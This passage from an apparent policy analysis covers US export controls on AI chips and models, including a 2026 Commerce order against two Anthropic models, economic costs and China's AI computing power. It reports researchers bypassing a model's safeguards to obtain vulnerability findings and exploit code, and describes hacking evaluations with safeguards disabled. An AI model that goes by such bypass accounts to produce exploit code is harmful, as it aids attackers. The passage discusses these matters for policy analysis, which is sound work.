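American officials can visit a buyer before they approve a license and again after the goods arrive. In China, the Commerce Ministry has to agree to a visit, and its staff accompany the inspectors. Visits work fairly well for a machine tool, which stays in one place and makes parts an inspector can examine. In a data center, the inspector can count the servers and check their serial numbers but can't see what customers were training there last month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions of the H200 licenses are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

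BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). More inspectors would find more missing servers, but they would help less when a buyer keeps servers at the promised location and uses them part of the time for military work.

Many of the Chinese military's suppliers are also civilian companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, identified 273 suppliers in the military's published contracts for AI equipment. Most were private technology companies, and only 8 percent appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. The contracts are several years old and exclude secret work, but they show why a list of known military suppliers misses so many companies.

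A company that sells the same warehouse software to supermarkets and army depots has no separate military product to restrict. If officials treat the whole company as a military user because of one army contract, they also cut off chips for its supermarket business. In an industry where such contracts are common, this comes close to a technology-wide control. If officials restrict only the army contract, the company can buy chips for its civilian business and use them for the army work too.

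### The 2025 control on model weights

Officials can avoid guessing about buyers by controlling the model instead of the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and lets customers use it only over a network. The threshold was five times the estimated training computation of GPT-4. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s, under the assumptions in the earlier table of training runs.

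The entry controlled model weights but did not stop a customer in Brazil from sending questions to a model on a server in Virginia. Controlling the weights made sense as a protection against copying, because anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and train it further for military work.

The rule exempted openly published weights, since a license requirement can't keep a file from anyone who can download it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open development outside the controls. Reuters had already reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military question-answering tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta.

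The number of training operations was also an uncertain guide to danger. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that using such thresholds confuses the amount of computing with what a model can do, and cited work showing that developers could match large models with far less computing. Better methods also weaken such a threshold over time, just as they weaken limits on chips. If they halve every year the operations needed for a given ability, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take an eighth of that in 2028, well below the threshold.

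BIS never enforced the entry and repealed it with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had restricted two models in a different way.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

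Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes its terms. Anthropic needed a license to export either model to "any destination worldwide" or to provide it to a "foreign person" anywhere, even in the United States. That applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees there, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

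Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, although the letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters also obtained the letter and described the concern as misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

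The ability at issue was finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

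When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government could check it because the other models were available. If the result is right, the order did not deny foreigners any dangerous ability that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. It may still have denied them abilities that a better jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards) would have exposed. Anthropic itself describes Mythos as better at such work than all but the most skilled human experts.

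### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) put the number of organizations at about 100. Fable remained unavailable. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that on the same day OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration and agreed to let officials screen the users.

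On June 30, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both Anthropic models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

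The settlement was much closer to a capability-based control than the order had been. The order let Americans ask either model anything but barred Canadians from using them at all. The classifier blocks the same requests from both groups and allows all others.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the order was weak in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the military-intelligence rule applies to certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from everywhere. Lutnick also relied on section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, asked whether the department had followed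 the interagency and public notice process in that section. Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one.

The larger question is whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. A foreign engineer who handles the weights probably has. An ordinary user never sees the weights or the source code, and BIS had long treated the use of remote computers as a service. The government's best argument is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But a skilled programmer can similarly reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and giving that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order partly on these grounds.

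A narrower theory would treat a model's individual answers as exports. Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that the law already controls, such as details of weapons. Controlling answers would target the dangerous output, but Anthropic would have to recognize controlled information in millions of conversations. Lutnick's letter also covered the models as a whole, not individual answers.

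### Allies, defenders and rivals

The 2025 entry had largely spared companies in 18 partner countries, but the 2026 order applied the same restrictions to a British hospital as to a Russian spy agency. British users lost access to Fable three days after its launch, along with everybody else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that countries should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

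The order also took a defensive tool away from American users. The National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which it had been using, according to Nextgov. In ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), a group of cybersecurity executives and experts argued that the ban could help America's adversaries. Defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds security flaws, so withholding it protects systems only if attackers can't get another one.

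Foreign developers quickly advertised alternatives. On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and a Japanese developer promoted another model as free from the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls these releases responses to the order. But the order could have affected only their timing and advertising, because a leading model can't be trained that quickly. The paper also reports that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, because the order lasted less than three weeks.

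The effect on trust may last longer than the order did. Five senators warned in a letter that customers would guard against sudden bans by choosing Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked for public standards that distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. Kessler, by contrast, told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government's voluntary review of new models.

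### Testing a model for dangerous abilities

Officials can measure what a model does in a way that they can't measure a chip's future use. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
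|---|---|---|
| Took full control of a flawed program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A human expert would need about 20 hours for the network attack. These figures could support a performance threshold like those the list sets for magnetometers. Officials could, for example, require a license for any model that completes such an attack in more than half of its attempts, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. They would need to revise the test often, because models improve quickly and developers may train for a test they have seen.

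The testers turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which is more than ordinary customers get. Officials therefore have to judge a closed model's safeguards as well as the model itself, and the dispute over Fable was entirely about safeguards. Officials can mostly ignore an open model's safeguards, because a user who has the weights can remove them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

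Hacking is also unusually easy to test, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails. Khlaaf and colleagues think the debate has neglected surveillance and target selection, which armies already use AI for. How well a model does these tasks depends heavily on the data it gets, including personal data that companies collect for advertising. Khlaaf and colleagues would restrict that data and keep military systems separate from commercial models. A laboratory test of the general model would miss much of the ability that an army adds later with its own records.

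A test gives officials a reason to restrict a model, but they still need the power to withhold it. The United States can't refuse China a license for a Chinese model. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Washington's voluntary review excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press. Controls on models can therefore limit access to an ability only while closed American models are well ahead in it. In July 2026 they were still well ahead in hacking, but a Chinese model that had broken into a whole simulated network at least once was about to become free to download.

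### Has AI outgrown control through chips?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the British research institute Chatham House in April 2026, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI. Demand is so high that smuggling is profitable. Developers now make much of their progress through better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Much of the benefit of AI also comes from using it widely across the economy, often with small models that don't need the best chips.

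Chatham House proposes keeping hardware controls while adding limits on who can query powerful models and at what scale, and identity checks on people who use advanced systems through the cloud. A rival would find it harder to get around all three measures than any one of them. Allies would have to adopt the same rules, or users would go wherever the rules were weakest.

Craig Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk took the opposite view in *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing for Congress from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors strict controls. They argued that computing power still decides who can build the most advanced AI, and stressed that the United States and its allies still control the chokepoints. Laboratories with more chips can also use efficient methods, so those methods don't refute this view. DeepSeek is also a poor example of success without good chips, because it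 trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, fast chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

The added query limits and identity checks work only when a company runs the model for its customers. They don't affect an open model that a buyer runs on its own computers, and the strongest open models are Chinese. Chips are still the main thing Washington can restrict to slow development of the next one. But Chatham House is right that hardware controls come too late to keep an army from using an existing model of modest size, and query limits would too.

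## What the semiconductor controls cost and what they achieved

Since October 2022, American controls have kept most of the fastest AI chips and many chipmaking machines out of China. The costs of the controls are easier to measure than the benefits. A lost sale appears in a company's accounts, but nobody can observe the AI models and weapons that Chinese developers would have built with the chips they didn't get.

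### American suppliers after BIS lists a customer

The most detailed evidence on costs comes from bans on selling to listed Chinese organizations. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2025) examines these bans for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It starts with 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the Entity List, the Military End User List or the Unverified List, which names buyers that BIS has been unable to check. A commercial database of business relationships linked 92 of these organizations to 358 suppliers. Of these suppliers, 176 were selling to one of the organizations around the time BIS listed it.

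They compared the affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. The comparison helps rule out other explanations, such as the 2018 and 2019 tariffs, which affected exporters to China whether or not BIS had listed their customers.

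In the 20 trading days after a listing, a supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than movements in the wider market would explain. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the stock market sample.

The total adds up listings from 2010 to 2022, and a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so the total isn't an annual loss. Large companies also dominate the average, because suppliers had mean assets of $15 billion but median assets of only $1.9 billion. Results varied widely, and after a quarter of the listings the supplier's shares did at least 2.4 percent better than expected.

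Company accounts and bank records also show losses:

| Measure | Change at affected suppliers, compared with similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Term loans from large banks | Down by almost half |
| Number of customers | Down about 13% |

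Banks also charged these suppliers higher interest and lent to them for shorter periods.

The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the following three years, they gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and the share of their customers in Europe and friendly Asian countries did not rise. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed about 40 percent fewer new ones. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 60 to 68 percent, but its published coefficients imply about 40.) Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one.

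A ban on selling to one named company can therefore reduce trade with many others. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's website, found a similar effect after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

The New York Fed study does not measure the 2022 chip rule directly. That rule bars certain products from every buyer in China, while the study concerns named buyers, and its company accounts end in 2022. The suppliers it covers also include makers of industrial machinery and other electronics. The chip rule could have cost suppliers more, because it covers a whole country, or less, because chipmakers soon had eager customers elsewhere. The study's estimates for revenue and jobs also leave out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing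 was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Leaving these out tilts the estimates toward larger effects, though the full sample gave similar, less precise results.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the paper's authors, accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. It sees the main danger as competitors filling the orders and helping China catch up. Crosignani and colleagues found some evidence of this. Companies in allied countries that supplied the listed Chinese firms increased their revenue by about 14 to 17 percent compared with similar companies. CSIS wants controls that also block foreign suppliers, while Crosignani and colleagues suggest policies that create more demand at home, but neither approach would restore the lost sales to China.

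### A model of complete separation

*Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research institute, estimates the cost of controls much broader than the current US ones, which restrict only some chips. In its main scenario, American chip companies lose all their sales in China. ITIF presents this hypothetical as a warning about where broader controls could lead.

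The basic calculation is short. In 2024 the world bought $630.5 billion of chips, China bought 24 percent of them, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of China's purchases:

630.5 × 0.24 × 0.507 = about $77 billion.

That is the lost revenue in the first year. American chip companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, so ITIF estimates that research spending would fall by about $14 billion. It also estimates that the industry would lose more than 80,000 jobs, in proportion to revenue, and that the rest of the economy would lose 5.7 jobs for each of these, or almost 500,000.

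The results depend on several assumptions:

- American companies find no other buyers for the chips.
- Foreign competitors take over all the sales, in proportion to their current market shares, and Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them.
- Research spending and employment fall at the same rate as revenue.
- American companies have the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip.

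The New York Fed study gives some support to the first assumption and the one about jobs, since the suppliers it examined found few new customers and cut employment almost as much as revenue fell. It did not examine research spending. The assumption about foreign competitors does not fit the most advanced chips, because Washington has applied the foreign direct product rule to them since 2022. That assumption also leaves out a likely side effect. If South Korean factories sent more memory chips to China, they would have fewer to sell elsewhere, and American companies could pick up some of those orders.

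Under ITIF's assumptions, Chinese companies would gain about $9 billion of the lost sales, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion. A unilateral ban would thus mostly move business from American companies to their competitors in friendly countries.

The AI boom has already made ITIF's forecast too low. ITIF expected the whole American chip industry to earn about $396 billion a year by the end of the decade without separation from China. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia alone had annualized revenue of more than $460 billion, though that includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips.

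### How Nvidia lost a market and kept growing

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 license requirement of April 2025 and disclosed that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter. It estimated the lost sales in the following quarter at about $8 billion.

Yet Nvidia's business as a whole grew quickly. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, China and Hong Kong supplied $7.1 billion of its revenue, or 26 percent. Three years later they supplied $17.1 billion, but that was only 13 percent of the total. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion of that, or about 2 percent.

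A company can lose a market and still grow quickly if it has more orders than it can fill. Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips are limited by how many TSMC can make and how much high-bandwidth memory Nvidia can get. When Nvidia has to refuse an order from China, it can use that capacity to supply data center companies elsewhere that are waiting for chips. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had already made it specifically for China. Most suppliers in the New York Fed study did not have other customers waiting, which may explain why they suffered more.

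Nvidia's growth therefore doesn't show that the controls cost nothing. The company might have raised prices or ordered more factory capacity if Chinese buyers had been competing for the same chips. The loss of Chinese orders would also hurt it more if demand fell elsewhere.

Meanwhile, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, Huawei, has gained customers. It expected its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. By October, Huawei executive Eric Xu was saying that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Beijing contributed to this shift by restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 after Washington had allowed them.

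Lawfare argues that policy reversals like those over the H20 could become "the worst of both worlds". If Chinese buyers stop trusting American supplies, the United States can lose both the revenue and the influence it hoped to gain from the sales.

### China's retaliation

China can impose costs too, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. These metals are used in lasers, electronics and the strong magnets inside electric motors and guided missiles. China also dominates production of several other minerals that chipmakers and arms makers need.

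China's clearest retaliation for the chip controls came in December 2024. One day after the United States announced restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Companies use gallium in radar chips, germanium in infrared optics and antimony in ammunition. None of the three is a rare earth.

In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and magnets made with them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week. China was responding to President Trump's new tariffs, so the damage can't all be attributed to the chip controls. But the license requirement did affect those controls, since in July Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the return of H20 sales as part of a deal over magnets.

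The link between American and Chinese controls was closer that autumn. On September 29, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also copied a method that Washington had used against Chinese chip buyers: foreign companies would need China's permission to export some goods made entirely outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. Beijing said it would normally refuse licenses for foreign military users and would review sales for making advanced chips case by case.

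After Trump and Xi met on October 30, both governments suspended these measures. To keep Chinese minerals available, Washington had to give up one of its own export controls, at least for a time. That rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. New mines and refineries elsewhere could reduce dependence on China, but they take years to build.

### Did the controls reduce China's computing power?

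Supporters of the chip controls often argue that they reduce the number of chips reaching China, which slows Chinese AI and leaves the Chinese military weaker. The evidence is strongest for the effect on chips.

Huawei's output is a useful guide to how well China can replace imported chips. The research group Epoch AI compared it with Nvidia's:

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
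| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power, measured in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Top speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of a leading chip, in gigabytes per second | 4,000 (Ascend 950DT) | 8,000 (B300) |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful, so their total computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950 processes 8-bit numbers about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting 384 chips into one system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, that system uses nearly four times as much electrical power as comparable Nvidia equipment.

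The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. It estimated the computing power of Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output would still grow, but Nvidia's would grow faster. The Council uses these figures to argue for keeping the controls, but their overlap with Epoch AI's estimate suggests that the result does not depend on one analyst's assumptions.

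Two parts of the control system seem to hold Huawei back. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The other constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips consist of:

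- 750,000 with slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity;
- 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling;
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 of a newer model with smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Only about one in six therefore uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had no other source of memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume.

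Huawei itself acknowledges a shortage. At its annual conference in September 2026, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In early December it asked prospective customers for its Ascend 960DT to find their own high-bandwidth memory (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Both are good evidence of a shortage because a company trying to win customers from Nvidia has every reason to play down such problems.

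Analysts disagree about whether Chinese factories can make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that making millions of Ascend processor dies a month would take less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that competition for SMIC's production lines could keep Cambricon, another Chinese designer, from tripling its output. If SemiAnalysis is right, the restrictions on finished AI chips and processor factories would have achieved much less without the later control on memory.

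The earlier chip limits also had a direct effect. Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, according to IEEE ComSoc. Together they could do only as much arithmetic as about 150,000 H100s, though even without the limits Chinese buyers might not have been able to afford or obtain a million H100s.

Smuggling filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's stock, which implies that China has roughly 2 million in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Together, these figures imply that China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. They account for arithmetic speed but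 not memory or software, and they don't show how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

Without the controls, China would almost certainly have more AI computing power. Its companies wanted faster chips than they could legally buy, so they bought weaker ones and paid smugglers for others. How much more China would have is uncertain, because its gap with the United States also reflects American companies' far higher spending on data centers. By 2026, Beijing's own import limits were restricting China's supply too. If 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, they had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei would make that year.

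### Did less computing power slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said that it did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a technical report on its V3.2 model in late 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model lagged behind leading closed models in world knowledge because the company had used less computing to train it. Both statements could be excuses, but the second is specific and technically plausible.

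The evidence from comparing finished models is more mixed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first date on which a public closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

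The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. It then grew by a day for every day without a better open model, so a single figure depends partly on release dates. Averages are less sensitive to them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, put the lag at two to five months, according to iFeng's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

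The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new work. All these estimates cover only open models, and some leading Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are closed.

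Even the direction of the trend is disputed. In Raschka's data, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was among the top ten in Artificial Analysis's main index. The best one trailed the leader by 18 points, up from 4 in January. Part of that change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, but American companies had also released several stronger models in quick succession. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap.

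A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given the difference in computing power. A simple model shows why. Suppose two countries use equally good methods, and the leader's computing power for training grows by a factor *G* each year. If the leader has *R* times as much as its rival, the rival's lag in years is

lag = log *R* / log *G*.

If *G* is 5 and *R* is 25, roughly the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, the rival should be two years behind. With the same *G*, a lag of 93 days would fit an *R* of only about 1.5.

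Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the difference. Besides Huawei's chips, they use chips they have imported, smuggled or rented. They can concentrate these on a few training runs, while American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. They also learn from published research and can train their models on answers from American models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. He also considers closed models more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar scores.

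The chip shortage may limit how widely companies can use Chinese AI more than it limits the best model's scores. A developer with few chips can still train one good model but has less capacity to run experiments and serve customers. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher. Scarce or inefficient chips could explain part of this difference, but so could GLM-5.4 needing more steps to finish a task.

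The evidence that the controls slowed Chinese AI is moderate at best. Developers' statements and the basic economics of training support this claim, but nobody has measured how good Chinese models would be without the controls. The current gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much the controls slowed China, because it also depends on talent, money, data and how fast American developers advance.

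### Did the controls make Chinese companies more self-reliant?

A control can speed up a rival's industry in the long run even if it causes shortages now. Crosignani and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing listed Chinese companies with unlisted ones that also bought from American suppliers. After being listed, companies formed roughly 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they appear to have replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones.

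This comparison is weaker than the one for American companies because it covers few listed companies and does not match them with unlisted companies in the same industry. BIS tends to list large technology companies, which the Chinese government was already urging to buy local products. Some of them might have changed suppliers anyway, as the earlier funding for Chinese quantum refrigerators suggests. Counting suppliers also doesn't show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones.

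Research on innovation has a similar problem. According to Crosignani and colleagues, a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei found that American controls unintentionally boosted Chinese innovation. Han, Jiang and Mei used patent records to measure how far the two countries' technologies depended on each other, and linked greater separation to more Chinese patents but lower productivity at Chinese companies. A company that has to reinvent a part it used to import may file many patents and still end up with a worse or more expensive product.

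Huawei's experience fits both findings. It has designed its own memory and a chip for work that needs less memory bandwidth, and it plans to stack layers of processor circuits to get around SMIC's limits. It might not have needed to take these steps if it could buy from TSMC and Samsung. But Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip with stacked circuits until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship a similar design made with a much better process. The controls have probably pushed China's chip industry toward independence, though it has not yet caught up.

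### Did the controls weaken the Chinese military?

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a test for export controls in 1958, which The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes. The target country must lose enough military strength to justify the losses to the country imposing the controls, including any loss of its own strength. China's mineral controls belong in that calculation because American weapons makers need those minerals.

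There is almost no public evidence on how the controls have affected military capabilities. Armies do not publish how well their targeting software works or how many warhead designs their supercomputers can test in a year. Counting Huawei's chips does not show this either, because a national shortage does not affect all users equally.

Suppose China has the equivalent of 2 million H100s and its army wants to train a model the size of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. On the earlier estimate, this would take about 700 H100s for 90 days, or about one in every 3,000 of China's total. Even if the controls had cut China's computing power in half, the army could still get these chips ahead of a commercial user such as a shopping website, because the government can decide who gets chips and is unlikely to deny them to the army.

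The controls are more likely to affect military projects that need the most capable models or very large computers. In the July 2026 tests by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 was much less successful at hacking than the best closed American models. These tests are one of the few public measurements of an ability with clear military value, but they do not show that the chip controls caused the gap or that the army lacked something better.

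The value of such a lag also depends on how the American military uses it. A few months' advantage could matter if American agencies use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. It is worth much less if the armed forces take two years to adopt the model.

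## Foreign researchers and joint projects under export controls

Export controls lead some students to study elsewhere and prevent some joint projects from starting. These losses to universities don't appear in company accounts. Studies have tried to measure them by counting papers, grants and researchers' moves between countries. They have found a clear decline in joint work between American and Chinese scientists, but it began before the main chip and quantum controls.

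### How controls reach a laboratory

An export control can affect a university laboratory in four ways:

- The laboratory may need a deemed-export license to share controlled know-how or source code with a student from China.
- It may need a license to send equipment to a partner abroad. Controls also limit what foreign scientists can buy for themselves. Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* warned that the chip rules would hurt China's civilian AI researchers first, and potentially any scientist there who needs a supercomputer.
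- If the partner is on the Entity List, the laboratory usually needs a license to send even ordinary goods.
- University lawyers may turn down work that the law allows.

Such caution is hard to measure. In April 2019 BIS put several Chinese universities, including Renmin and Tongji, on its Unverified List, which adds paperwork but does not ban exports. ChinaFile, an online magazine, expected joint work to continue but said American universities might "begin to think twice" about Chinese partners. Companies can be cautious too. IBM blocks Chinese internet addresses from its quantum cloud service, as Huber notes, even though BIS had long held that using a computer over a network was not an export.

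For deemed exports, BIS determines a person's nationality by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The deemed export rules don't apply to US permanent residents.

### The exclusion for fundamental research

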